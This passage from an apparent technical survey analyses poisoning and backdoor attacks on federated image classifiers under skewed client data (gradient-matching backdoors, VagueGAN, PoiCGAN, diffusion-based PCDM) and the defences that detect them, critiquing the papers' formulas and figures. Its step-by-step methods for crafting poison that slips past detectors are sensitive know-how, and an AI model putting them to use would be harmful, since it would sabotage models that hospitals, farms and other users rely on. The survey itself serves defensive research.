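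In their main example, the attacker wants the global model to classify 1s as 7s:

1. Each malicious client relabels its 1s as 7s and trains a copy of the global model on the result. A client with no 1s cannot contribute to the mistake.
2. The attacker averages these copies into a target model, which makes the mistake even if some of the malicious clients had no 1s.
3. Each malicious client takes 32 of its real 7s and alters their pixels, keeping the correct label, so that training on them would move the global model towards the target model.
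4. The sybils train on the altered 7s in the normal way and send in their updates.

The third step uses gradient matching, as the diffusion attack by Souri and colleagues does. With $w^r$ for the current global model and $w^{tar}$ for the target model, the attacker chooses the alterations $\Delta_i$ to minimise

$$1 - \cos\Big(w^r - w^{tar},\; \sum_i \nabla_w\, \ell\big(f_{w^r}(x_i + \Delta_i),\, y_i\big)\Big)$$

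Training moves a model against the gradient, so if the gradient points from the target model to the current one, a training step moves the current model towards the target. Zhu and colleagues don't limit the size of the alterations, so the images don't have to look like 7s to a person.

Like PI-SBA, this is a white-box attack, because the attacker needs the current global model in each round to calculate the alterations. The attacker can prepare the target model in advance by running a small federated training process among its own clients, as Zhu and colleagues did for CIFAR-10.

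In the default set-up, 20 of the 50 genuine clients were malicious, and each of those 20 created five sybils. The attacker therefore controlled 40% of the clients without the sybils, or 80% (120 of 150) with them. The sybils' influence would depend on how many examples each one reports, because the server weights updates by dataset size. All the clients took part in every round, and the attack ran for the last 50 rounds.

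With strong skew (α = 0.1), Zhu and colleagues' method made the global model classify 92.4% of the targeted images as the attacker wanted on MNIST, 80.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 63.7% on CIFAR-10. A simpler version, in which each malicious client used only its own target model and ignored the other classes, reached about 93% on Fashion-MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, but it reduced main task accuracy much more. They report that this accuracy was 7.6 to 17.3% higher with the full method, depending on the dataset.

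The attack copes with skew because 20 malicious clients together are likely to hold examples of every class. Client C has no 2s, so it could not build a target model that confuses 2s with 7s on its own. PI-SBA offers a way to attack with fewer compromised clients, but it relies on generated images. Zhu and colleagues did test malicious shares as low as 4%, or two genuine clients, and the attack became less successful as the share fell.

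### Newer attacks and other kinds of heterogeneity

Several recent backdoors that don't use a GAN appear to withstand label skew well. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) reports an ASR on CIFAR-10 of 99.9% at α = 0.7, 98.0% at 0.5 and 98.2% at 0.3, with main task accuracy between 88% and 91%. The server used Krum, which adopts the update closest to the others instead of averaging them all. If Krum picks the attacker's update, no honest updates are mixed in to suppress the trigger, so one of the two ways skew weakens a backdoor doesn't apply. The result may not hold for a server that averages updates.

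*DOPA* (2025) compares α = 0.9 with α = 0.1 for an attacker with a single client, and reports that the ASR stayed relatively stable against most defences. *SPA* (2025) also reports consistent results across levels of skew. Which missing data matters depends on the attack. SPA's attacker mainly lacks samples of the target class. PI-SBA's backdoor needs none of these, but it does need samples of the classes to be misclassified.

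These newer results do not show that skew has stopped mattering, because the experiments differ in too many ways. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that published attacks vary in their level of skew, the number of attackers and how often the attackers take part. It tested five kinds of backdoor under the same rules, with 10% of clients malicious and the server choosing clients at random. It split CIFAR-10 artificially, with α = 0.5, and FEMNIST naturally, with each client holding one writer's data. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack, with plain averaging.

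| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, artificial split | FEMNIST, split by writer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| Patch divided among the attackers | 37.8% | 0.2% |
| Rare images used as triggers | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| Patch optimised against the model (A3FL) | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| Triggers from a generator network (IBA) | 100% | 97.6% |

The columns also differ in the images, the model and the number of clients, so the type of split alone cannot explain the differences. Dao and colleagues attribute A3FL's weaker result on FEMNIST to the small grey images, which leave less room to optimise a patch.

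IBA is the only attack that did well on both. It trains a generator to make triggers instead of samples of missing classes, using the global model as a guide. The triggers imitate natural features of the target class so well that they made the model misclassify about 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning. Such triggers may depend less on which classes the attacker holds, although Dao and colleagues did not test this directly.

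Zawad and colleagues mainly used the divided patch attack. Dao and colleagues found that this attack works well only if the attackers take part in the same rounds, which is easy when half of the clients are malicious. Zawad and colleagues' success rates are therefore probably higher than attackers would achieve when the server picks clients from a mostly honest population, even if Zawad and colleagues are right about the effect of skew.

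Clients can also differ in ways that the heterogeneity index does not measure. *An Experimental Study of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Methods* (Qu, Balachandar and Rubin, 2021) distinguishes label skew in medical imaging from quantity skew, in which some hospitals have far more images than others, and acquisition skew, in which hospitals produce images differently. PI-SBA's experiments vary only label skew. Under acquisition skew, a malicious hospital might have scans of every condition and still not know what other hospitals' scans look like. PI-SBA's generator would not necessarily help, because its objective encourages covering all classes but has no term for covering different scanners.

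## Poison generated from the attacker's own data

Client C can also make poison without the global model, by training a GAN on its own 7s, 8s and 9s. Of the attacks that work this way, VagueGAN comes closest to covering both non-IID data and no knowledge of the victim model, because its tests include non-IID splits.

### Blurred images with correct labels

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *VagueGAN*, introduced the attack, and a journal published their extended version in 2026. Its purpose is to lower the global model's accuracy. For client C, it would go as follows:

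1. C trains a GAN on its own images, using an altered objective.
2. C stops the training early, while the generated images are still rough.
3. C generates blurred, noisy 7s, 8s and 9s and gives each one its correct label.
4. When the server selects C, it trains on these images in the normal way and returns the update.

Most of the attacks described so far attach a wrong label to an image or hide a trigger in it. VagueGAN instead generates poor-quality images with correct labels, which Sun and colleagues call "seemingly legitimate but noisy". The attacker chooses how poor to make the images. Very poor ones do more damage but are easier to notice, while good ones are nearly harmless.

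The correct labels also prevent C from using the attack to make the model classify 2s as 7s, because nothing in the poison associates 2s with the label 7. VagueGAN therefore has no attack success rate, and accuracy is the only measure of its effect.

### The theory of the suppression factor

The altered objective contains a suppression factor κ, which scales the discriminator's score from $D$ to $(1+\kappa)D$. Liu and colleagues describe the change as a way to ease the contest between the two networks, so that the generator can build flaws into its images. Sun and colleagues support it with a theoretical result, that the distribution of generated images ends up as

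$$p_g = \frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}\; p_{\text{data}}$$

This formula cannot be right, because a probability distribution must sum to 1 over all possible images. The real distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ does, so the right-hand side sums to $(1-\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.67 at κ = 0.2. The formula also would not explain blur, because multiplying by a constant keeps the relative likelihood of images the same as in the real data.

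The altered game is really the ordinary GAN game with its scores relabelled. If $D' = (1+\kappa)D$ stands for the scaled score, then, apart from a constant, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D'(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D'(G(z)))]$$

This is the game that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, with $D'$ as the discriminator. At its equilibrium, the generated distribution equals the real one, whatever the value of κ.

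In the altered game, the scaled score ends at one half, so the raw score $D$ ends at $1/(2(1+\kappa))$, or about 0.42 at κ = 0.2. Assuming that $D$ itself ends at one half, as it does in an ordinary GAN, can lead to the faulty formula.

The measurements do not depend on this derivation. Changing κ did change the quality of the images in Sun and colleagues' experiments, plausibly because the theory describes fully trained networks and VagueGAN stops training well before then. A discriminator that has barely trained gives scores near 0.5, which the altered objective treats as 0.6 when κ is 0.2. This changes the gradients that the generator receives in its first steps, so two generators with different values of κ could produce different images after the same short training, even if both would eventually reach the same result. If so, an attacker cannot calculate from κ how poor the images will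 be and has to find out by trial.

### VagueGAN's effect on IID and non-IID data

In Sun and colleagues' main comparison, 30% of the clients were malicious. The table shows the global model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, a much harder dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Split | No attack | VagueGAN | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 76.28% | 71.93% | 4.35 points |
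| CIFAR-10 | Non-IID | 73.61% | 67.79% | 5.82 points |
| Mini-ImageNet | IID | 49.25% | 29.35% | 19.90 points |
| Mini-ImageNet | Non-IID | 42.94% | 19.76% | 23.18 points |

On MNIST, accuracy fell by only about one point on either split.

The dataset affects the damage far more than the split does. MNIST digits are so easy to classify that honest clients can make up for a lot of bad data. On Mini-ImageNet, the model classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly even without an attack, and the same kind of poison removes 40% of its accuracy on the IID split and 54% on the non-IID one. The attacker's generator probably makes worse images on Mini-ImageNet too, because each client has few photographs of any one class.

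The poison does somewhat more damage on non-IID data, by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on Mini-ImageNet, with each drop measured against a clean model on the same split. The CIFAR-10 difference is small enough that variation between training runs could explain it. Measured against the clean IID model, the non-IID drop on CIFAR-10 would be 8.5 points, but the skew would account for nearly a third of that.

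For their non-IID split, Sun and colleagues refer to *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions* (2021), which divides each CIFAR-10 class among 80 clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.4. Two images drawn at random from the same client then belong to the same class about 28% of the time, compared with 10% for an even split and 33% for client C, which has equal numbers of three digits. A typical client therefore has most of its images in three or four classes and a few from others. The paper divides CIFAR-100 among 100 clients using the dataset's own grouping of classes into families such as fish and trees, so a client tends to get related classes. These methods cover only the two CIFAR datasets, so the degree of skew on MNIST and Mini-ImageNet is less certain.

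The attack might do more harm under skew for at least two reasons. First, fewer honest clients have good images of any given class, so there are fewer to offset the blurred ones. Second, the malicious clients withhold real images to the extent that they train on fakes instead, and those images may be hard to replace under skew. The second effect would occur even if the malicious clients left, so a test that removed 30% of the clients and added no poison would show how much of the damage comes from the generated images themselves.

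Sun and colleagues also tested label flipping, PoisonGAN (which learns from the global model) and an attack that adds plain noise to images. In some of these comparisons, plain noise lowered accuracy about as much as VagueGAN did. This is not very surprising, since both attacks give the model degraded images with the right labels, but it means the GAN contributes little to the damage in those cases. On MNIST, VagueGAN lowers accuracy by only about a point, so accuracy hardly distinguishes such attacks there. In the published version, Sun and colleagues claim a better balance between effectiveness and stealth, which is a more modest claim than doing the most damage. The argument for using a GAN therefore depends mainly on how well its images and the resulting updates avoid detection.

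Another team, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), tested VagueGAN on computer network data instead of images in *Federated Learning Under Attack*. They also tested label flipping and an attack that alters the input features. One of their ten clients was malicious, a third of the share in Sun and colleagues' comparison. What "vague" means is less clear for network data than for images. A blurred image of a 7 still shows a 7, but a generated traffic record with slightly wrong values may describe traffic that no network could produce.

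### Fake leaves from a shared generator

An attacker can do more damage by also changing the labels. In *GAN-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks and Their Mitigation in Federated Learning Systems*, Psychogyios, Velivassaki and colleagues (2023) did this with photographs of grapevine leaves, which the model classifies as healthy or as having one of three diseases. A vineyard that relied on a poisoned model could leave a disease untreated.

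This attacker is closer to a true black-box attacker than most in federated learning. It cannot read or alter the weights of the models on the clients it controls, cannot change how they train, and does not know how the server combines updates. It can add new images to the clients' data but cannot alter existing ones. The attack begins in the first round, whereas PoisonGAN has to wait until the global model is good enough to learn from.

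The malicious clients, 30% of the total, pooled their images to train the generator. The full dataset has 4,639 photographs, of which 1,076 show leaf blight, so the attacker had at most about 320 of these. A GAN trained on so few images can easily memorise or repeat them. To get more training data from them, Psychogyios and colleagues gave the discriminator randomly flipped, rotated, zoomed and shifted copies. They judged the results by eye and with the Fréchet Inception distance, which is lower when the generated images as a group are more like the real ones. It fell from about 500 after five passes through the data to about 160 after 80. That is still poor for a current image generator, but the fakes only had to look like diseased leaves to a small classifier.

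In the targeted attack, all the malicious clients received fake images labelled as healthy, generated by a GAN trained only on leaf blight. Without the attack, the global model classified 2.5% of leaf blight images as healthy. The attack raised this to 58% according to the paper's detailed results, or 56% according to its abstract. Accuracy on the other classes stayed much the same.

This is a strong effect, given that the malicious clients also kept training on their real, correctly labeled leaf blight images. The poison had to outweigh those images as well as the data of the other 70% of clients. Psychogyios and colleagues limited the number of fake images so that malicious clients would not take noticeably longer to train, but they do not report how many fakes they added.

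The second attack was meant to lower overall accuracy. A GAN trained on all four classes produced a mixture of leaves, and each malicious client labelled them at random, so about a quarter of the labels would be correct by chance. The abstract reports a drop in accuracy of up to 25%, and the detailed results report one of around 25 to 30%. Elsewhere, however, Psychogyios and colleagues give 50% as the accuracy under attack and describe a recovery to 62% as matching an unattacked model, which would make the drop only 12 points.

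The experiments did not test whether the GAN was necessary. An attacker who can add images but not alter existing ones could add copies of real leaf blight photographs labeled "healthy". The same photograph would then appear twice on a client with different labels, and the two copies' effects on training might partly cancel out. A generated image avoids that contradiction, which may be the best reason to use one, but only a comparison of the two methods would show whether it makes a difference.

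None of this is evidence about non-IID data, because every client had images of all four classes in roughly the same proportions as the full dataset. Psychogyios and colleagues also assume that no class exists only on honest clients, which rules out the problem that client C faces.

### Swapping labels inside the GAN

PoiCGAN, by Liu and colleagues, also makes images of one class with the label of another, but it builds the wrong label into the training of a conditional GAN. Suppose C wants the global model to read 7s as 2s. The source class is 7 and the target label is 2. C's discriminator learns from three kinds of pairs:

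- Real 7s with the label 2, which it should accept as real.
- Real images of C's other digits with their correct labels, which it should also accept.
- Generated images with the label 2, which it should reject as fake.

For a source class $s$ and target label $t$, the discriminator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x_i|y_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x_s|t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z|t)\,|\,t))\big], \quad i \neq s$$

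The discriminator has learned that a real "2" looks like a 7, so it steers the generator towards 7s whenever the label is 2. The poisoned samples therefore already carry the wrong label. Liu and colleagues call this automatic label flipping, but it amounts to relabelling the 7s as 2s and then training an ordinary conditional GAN on the relabelled data. Psychogyios and colleagues got the same kind of sample by changing the labels after generation.

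The printed objective for the generator has the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues give it as

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z|t)\,|\,t))\big]$$

and the generator is supposed to minimise it. If the discriminator gives a fake a score of 0.9, meaning that it is almost fooled, this loss is 2.30. If the score is 0.1, the loss is only 0.11. A generator that followed the formula would learn to get caught. The same sign appears in the paper's algorithm, but it contradicts both the explanation in the text, which has the generator push the score towards 1, and the standard loss that Liu and colleagues print earlier. Since their generated images did come to resemble the source class, the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the code they ran.

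Another flaw in the design would matter less in practice. An attacker who also has real images of the target class includes them among the correctly labelled pairs. The discriminator then accepts two kinds of image under the target label, and the generator can produce either. With six equally sized classes and the sampling that Liu and colleagues describe, the target label appears with five source images for every real target image. An ideal generator would reproduce this mix, so one in six of its fakes would be correctly labelled and harmless.

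Like VagueGAN, PoiCGAN works best with a generator that is only partly trained. When Liu and colleagues varied the length of the GAN's training on one dataset, the ASR rose and then fell. They suggest that images generated early in training have too few features of the source class for the model to connect with the target label. Very realistic images turn the attack into plain label flipping, which they argue conflicts too strongly with what the model learns from honest clients.

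### PoiCGAN's success rate

Liu and colleagues tested PoiCGAN on industrial inspection images of power line faults, steel surface defects, and textures such as wood and fabric. Eight of the 20 clients were malicious, and the attack ran from round 50 to the end of training at round 200. In the rounds they poisoned, the malicious clients trained only on poisoned samples. They did not amplify their updates in the main tests. In a separate test, amplification raised the ASR but greatly reduced main task accuracy.

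PoiCGAN's attack success rate (ASR) averaged 83.97% over the three datasets, 15.57 to 30.8 points higher than the averages for three other attacks. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 83.97% as the margin over the other attacks. Main task accuracy averaged 85.13%, a drop of 8.87 points, while the other attacks lowered it by more than 20 points on average.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Two of the datasets have six classes, so the source class should make up about a sixth of their test images. The clean models averaged 94% accuracy. If the attack reduced accuracy on the source class from 94% to at most 16%, that alone would lower overall accuracy by about 13 points. The reported drop is four points smaller. Improvement in the other classes could explain the difference only if most of their errors disappeared during the attack, which seems unlikely when two-fifths of the clients were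 training on poisoned data.

Liu and colleagues more likely measured the ASR and the accuracy on different sets of images. The success rates they report against defended servers support this. On steel and textures, every rate is a multiple of 5%, and on power lines every rate matches a whole number of images out of 23. The steel test set has 90 images per class, but 25% or 55% of 90 is not a whole number. So the rates probably come from about 20 images per dataset. For textures, Liu and colleagues report an ASR of 80% without a defence. If that was 16 images out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. PoiCGAN may still be better than the attacks it was compared with, but samples this small don't justify the second decimal place in 83.97%.

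The way the malicious clients train may also raise the ASR. All of the poison carries the target label, so a client that trains only on poison learns to give that label to every image. Some of this tendency will carry over to the global model, and any source-class image that receives the target label as a result counts as a success. Determining how much of the ASR comes from the generated features would require knowing how often images of other classes also received the target label. The high main task accuracy suggests that this was not common.

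Liu and colleagues don't say how they divided the images among the clients, and none of their tests varies label skew. They criticise an earlier attack for assuming IID data, which they say makes it hard to use in federated learning, but their results don't show how well PoiCGAN works on non-IID data. If they divided the 1,260 steel training images evenly, each client had 63, or about ten per class, so the generator would have learned the source class from very few examples unless the malicious clients pooled their data.

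### Classes the attacker does not hold

None of these generators can supply the digits that C lacks. With VagueGAN, C could blur only its own 7s, 8s and 9s. PoiCGAN needs real images of the source class but not of the target class, because the networks take the target label only as a number. C could therefore use it to try to get its own digits misclassified as any other digit, but not to get the digits it lacks misclassified. Relabelling the output afterwards, as with the leaves, has the same limit.

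Skew helps C poison the classes it does have. In the three-client example, only C has 7s, 8s and 9s, so no honest update would correct what the model learns about them from C. But C would hardly need a GAN for this. It could relabel its real images or just send nothing useful, and the model would never learn those digits properly.

In a larger system, an attacker can pool data from several malicious clients to obtain digits that a single client lacks, as Psychogyios and colleagues did. If each malicious client holds three of the ten digits, chosen at random, the chance that a particular digit is missing from all $m$ of them is $0.7^m$.

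| Malicious clients that pool their data | Digits missing from the pool, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.3 |

The assumption that honest clients have no classes that the attacker lacks is reasonable with ten malicious clients, even under strong skew, but unrealistic with one or two. The number of malicious clients matters here, rather than their share. An attacker with 1% of 1,000 clients could probably assemble every digit, while an attacker with 10% of ten clients would have the data of only one. Real skew is often less random than this. Hospitals in one region may all lack cases of the same disease, so an attacker who pooled their scans would still have none.

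In VagueGAN's non-IID setting, each malicious client can train its generator separately, but when 30% of the clients are malicious, together they probably hold most of the classes and blur them all. The drop of 5.82 points on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects a large group of attackers with varied data, and is only weak evidence about a lone client with three classes. Overall accuracy also does not show which classes suffered. A lone client could do some harm to classes it lacks, because all classes share most of a network's layers and training on blurred 7s changes those layers too. But an honest client with only 7s, 8s and 9s also pulls the model away from the other digits, and averaging with the other clients normally repairs this. Measuring what the blur adds would require confining the attackers to a few classes, reporting accuracy separately for the rest, and comparing the result with honest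 clients holding the same few classes.

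## Detecting generated poison when honest clients also differ

In federated learning the server never sees the clients' images, so it has to look for poison in the updates they send. Most defences rely on poisoned updates standing out from honest ones, but an honest client with only 7s, 8s and 9s also sends an update that stands out. Mei and colleagues argue that this makes most existing defences unsuitable for federated learning with label skew.

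### Why skew might hide an attacker

Step by step, the argument is:

1. A server that cannot see the data finds poison by looking for updates that differ from the rest.
2. Label skew makes honest updates differ from one another.
3. A poisoned update differs no more than these honest ones do.
4. Any cut-off strict enough to remove the attackers will therefore remove honest clients too, and any cut-off loose enough to keep the honest clients will let attackers through.

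Suppose the server measures how far each update is from the average. With IID data, the honest clients' updates might all be between 0.9 and 1.1 away and the attacker's 2.0 away, so a cut-off of 1.5 removes only the attacker. With non-IID data, the honest distances might range from 1.0 to 3.0. A cut-off of 1.5 would remove many honest clients, and raising it to 3.0 to keep them all would also keep the attacker.

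Removing an honest client also does more harm when client data is skewed. With IID data, the remaining clients have similar images, but in the three-client example, removing client A would remove every 0, 1, 2 and 3 from training.

The third step is the weakest. An attacker who multiplies their update by ten may stand out no matter how much the honest clients differ. Poison can also be unusual in ways that skew is not, for example by being too regular. Some defences avoid the first step because they examine the finished model rather than individual updates.

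VagueGAN, which trains on blurred images with correct labels, escapes most detectors even when the data is IID. Sun and colleagues also observed that its influence on the global model made some honest clients' models look like outliers.

### A defence that looks for too much consistency

Several common defences compress each client's model to a few numbers and look for outliers. The compression can use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the models vary most, or UMAP, a nonlinear alternative. Models trained on VagueGAN's data lie among the honest ones after compression, so neither method finds many of them.

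Sun and colleagues, who designed VagueGAN, noticed a different sign of poisoning. A GAN's images tend to resemble one another, so a client that trains on them sends very similar models each round. An honest client also reuses the same images, but they are more varied, so its models vary more. Sun and colleagues' Model Consistency-Based Defense (MCD) looks for clients whose models are too similar from round to round.

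MCD uses PCA to reduce every model to a point $\theta_t$ with two coordinates. Over a period of 80 rounds, it collects the set $Q_i$ of points from client $i$ and calculates two measures:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{\theta_t \in Q_i} \theta_t \qquad\qquad d_i = \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{\theta_t \in Q_i} \lVert \theta_t - c_i \rVert$$

The centroid $c_i$ is the average position of the client's models, and the footprint $d_i$ is their average distance from it. MCD compares both with baseline values $c_{\text{base}}$ and $d_{\text{base}}$. These come from at least one client that the server knows to be honest, which can be the server itself, and from other clients with similar measures. Each client then gets an abnormality score:

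$$h_i = \frac{\lVert c_i - c_{\text{base}} \rVert}{d_{\text{base}}} + 2\,\lvert d_{\text{base}} - d_i \rvert$$

The server excludes any client whose score is more than a chosen multiple of the median, where the multiple lies between 1 and 3.

In a published example with four VagueGAN attackers among 20 clients, the baseline footprint was 5.55. The attackers' footprints ranged from 0.92 to 1.35, and the other clients' from 3.29 to 8.33. The centroids did not separate the two groups, since one honest client's was farther from the baseline (5.2) than one attacker's (4.3).

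The published scores do not quite follow the formula. The formula gives a score of about 6 for the honest client with a footprint of 8.33, but the paper reports 0.43. In this example the scores seem to penalise a footprint only if it is too small, which would be a sensible rule for catching GANs. With the published scores, a multiple of 2.5 would exclude only the four attackers, but 1.5 would also exclude four honest clients, even though the data was IID.

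Sun and colleagues tested MCD on Fashion-MNIST with IID data and 20 clients, five of which took part in each round. The table gives the number of attackers each defence detected, averaged over ten runs, when six of the 20 clients were malicious.

| Attack | MCD | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Label flipping with PoisonGAN | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Light noise added to images | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
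| VagueGAN | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

VagueGAN alone lowered accuracy from 87.97% to 84.77%. MCD restored it to 87.89%, but PCA only to 84.97%. The detectors CONTRA, DnC, LoMar and FedDMC also failed to separate VagueGAN's models from honest ones.

PCA was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Sun and colleagues used distances on a PCA plot to choose VagueGAN's settings, which adjusted the attack to escape that kind of defence. The PoisonGAN result also comes from a mild version of that attack, in which generated images added only 10% to each malicious client's data before the labels were flipped. PCA and UMAP found slightly more attackers with these images than with label flipping alone, so generated data does not always make an attack harder to detect.

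### MCD under label skew

Sun and colleagues did not test MCD on non-IID data. They report how many attackers it found but not how many honest clients it excluded. Accuracy recovered, which suggests that excluding any honest clients did little harm, but with IID data the server could exclude several without losing much.

Skew would probably weaken the centroid measure, because client C's honest models would be some distance from those of a baseline client with all ten digits. Its effect on the footprint is harder to predict. An honest client with one or two classes has less varied data, which might make its models more consistent and therefore more like an attacker's. But each round it receives a global model that other clients have pulled in different directions, which might scatter its models. An experiment would need to compare the footprints of GAN attackers with those of honest clients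 that hold few classes.

MCD also needs each client to take part many times. When five of 20 clients take part in each round, each client sends about 20 models in 80 rounds. A phone that takes part once in 200 rounds would have no measurable footprint. Even in this 20-client system, the attackers can influence the model for 80 rounds before the first check.

MCD also depends on the attacker using the same GAN throughout. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a more adaptive attacker could avoid producing consistent models.

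### Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model

In May 2026, mostly the same team published PCDM, an attack designed to remove the consistency that MCD detects. Sun and colleagues attribute that consistency to mode collapse, so they replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which is less prone to it. PCDM also adds a random vector to the diffusion model's features during image generation, which makes the poison more harmful.

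Diffusion models normally need much more computation than GANs. PCDM needs less than a standard diffusion model because it takes about 20 large steps instead of 1,000 small ones, which also leaves the images rough. It generated 3,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in 211 seconds on a data-centre processor, compared with 189 seconds for VagueGAN and 1,445 for a standard diffusion model.

The next table shows the accuracy of the global model when 30% of clients are malicious and no defence is used. Sun and colleagues created the non-IID split with a Dirichlet distribution at α = 0.5.

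| Dataset | Split | No attack | VagueGAN | PCDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IID | 98.7% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| MNIST | Non-IID | 98.4% | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | IID | 88.0% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Non-IID | 87.3% | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 76.3% | 71.9% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-IID | 73.6% | 67.8% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | IID | 55.7% | 39.4% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-IID | 53.4% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

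PCDM did slightly more damage than VagueGAN in seven of the eight rows. The exception is non-IID CIFAR-100, which contradicts the paper's statement that PCDM was the most effective attack under non-IID conditions. Skew had no consistent effect on PCDM. The drop was larger with non-IID data than with IID data on CIFAR-10 (7.3 points versus 4.6) but smaller on CIFAR-100 (16.2 versus 18.4).

PCDM's comparison with VagueGAN may be unfair. The PCDM paper's figures for the older attacks match those in the earlier VagueGAN paper to the first decimal place, although the VagueGAN paper describes 60 clients with 10 per round and the PCDM paper describes 100 with 20 per round. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree so closely. Either one paper misdescribes its set-up, or the team reused old figures and compared them with new ones from a different system. This matters because most of the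 differences between PCDM and VagueGAN are small.

### PCDM against eleven defences

Sun and colleagues tested PCDM against eight defences that try to identify malicious clients, including PCA, UMAP and MCD, and three that change how the server combines updates. They ran the first eight on Fashion-MNIST but do not say whether the data was IID. According to the paper, MCD did better than the others against noise and GAN poison, but none of the eight detected PCDM effectively. On a PCA plot, PCDM's models covered about the same area as the honest ones and a much larger area than VagueGAN's.

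The paper summarises detection with a composite score, which gives 60% of the weight to finding attackers and 40% to not flagging honest clients. This score is easy to misread because a defence that flags nobody scores 40 out of 100 and one that flags everybody scores 60. A score of 50 can therefore mean that a defence does not distinguish attackers from honest clients at all.

The other three defences are more relevant to the argument about skew, because one of them, LASA, is designed for non-IID data. Multi-Krum averages only the updates that are closest to their neighbours. SignGuard filters updates by their size and the pattern of positive and negative changes. LASA keeps only the largest changes in each update, then judges it layer by layer on size and direction.

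Judging each layer separately could help when data is skewed across clients. A client whose data covers only three digits might differ from the others mainly in the final layers, which separate the classes. LASA could discard those layers and keep the rest, while Multi-Krum has to accept or reject the client's whole update.

For these tests, Sun and colleagues used a larger model, ResNet-18. The table gives its accuracy under PCDM.

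| Dataset | Aggregation | No attackers | 30% malicious | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain averaging | 90.25% | 84.73% | 5.52 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 83.51% | 82.79% | 0.72 points |
| CIFAR-10 | SignGuard | 89.90% | 85.32% | 4.58 points |
| CIFAR-10 | LASA | 91.95% | 85.84% | 6.11 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain averaging | 65.99% | 55.26% | 10.73 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-Krum | 52.66% | 50.68% | 1.98 points |
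| CIFAR-100 | SignGuard | 63.64% | 56.83% | 6.81 points |
| CIFAR-100 | LASA | 63.96% | 61.15% | 2.81 points |

LASA prevented almost three-quarters of the damage from PCDM on CIFAR-100, so Sun and colleagues' conclusion that PCDM is a substantial threat to all of these defences is too strong for that dataset. On CIFAR-10, LASA prevented none of the damage, although final accuracy was still about one percentage point higher than with plain averaging.

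Multi-Krum almost stopped the attack, but it lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on CIFAR-100 even with no attackers. An operator would have been better off with plain averaging, even with 30% of clients malicious. This loss is consistent with the argument that skew can make a defence reject too many useful honest updates. But averaging fewer updates can lower accuracy on any split, and Sun and colleagues do not specify the split for these tests. For the same reason, the LASA results are not clear evidence about non-IID data.

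The team also tested PCDM on VRAI, a collection of real vehicle images in seven classes. Accuracy fell under every aggregation method as the malicious share rose from 10% to 30%.

### PoiCGAN against Krum, RLR and FLAME

PoiCGAN generates images of one class labelled as another. Liu and colleagues tested it against Krum, RLR and FLAME, each on a different dataset, with 40% of clients malicious. Krum, unlike Multi-Krum, keeps only one update. RLR adjusts the learning rate when clients' updates disagree in an unusual way. FLAME groups similar updates, discards outliers, limits the size of the rest and adds noise.

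| Defence | Images | PoiCGAN's ASR | ASR of three older attacks | Main task accuracy under PoiCGAN | Accuracy of the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Power lines | 56.5% | 8.7–13.0% | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| RLR | Steel defects | 70.0% | 25.0–55.0% | 77.3% | 94.4% |
| Krum | Textures | 75.0% | 10.0–25.0% | 87.8% | 99.2% |

PoiCGAN's mean attack success rate (ASR) was 67.17%, while the older attacks averaged between 16% and 30%. Each defence was tested on only one dataset, so we can't tell whether FLAME is stronger than Krum or the power line images are harder to attack. Each dataset also has only about 20 test images, so PoiCGAN's true ASR under FLAME could plausibly be between 37% and 74%. On textures, Krum lowered PoiCGAN's ASR from 80% to 75%, which would be a difference of one image.

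The attack was also not very stealthy in two tests. On steel defects, accuracy was 17 points below the clean model's, which an operator who knew what to expect would notice. The defences themselves may have caused some of the drop, since accuracy on textures was also between 86% and 92% when the older attacks failed.

A malicious share of 40% is particularly difficult for Krum to handle, because its formal guarantee covers at most three attackers in a round of ten clients. In this set-up, about two-thirds of rounds would include four or more. Krum still provided some protection, since the older attacks failed under the same conditions, but PoiCGAN might succeed less often with fewer attackers.

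If several malicious clients train on similar GAN-generated images, their updates will be close together. MCD can use this similarity to catch them, but it may also help them pass Krum, which selects updates with close neighbours. Data skew could make this worse by spreading the honest updates further apart. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

To measure stealth, Liu and colleagues also compared the average positions of honest and poisoned models on a PCA plot. The two averages were more than five times closer together for PoiCGAN than for any of the older attacks. But the honest and poisoned models still formed two distinct clusters, so a server that looked for clusters instead of distant outliers might have detected the poisoned models.

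### A limit on size and an attack that obeys it

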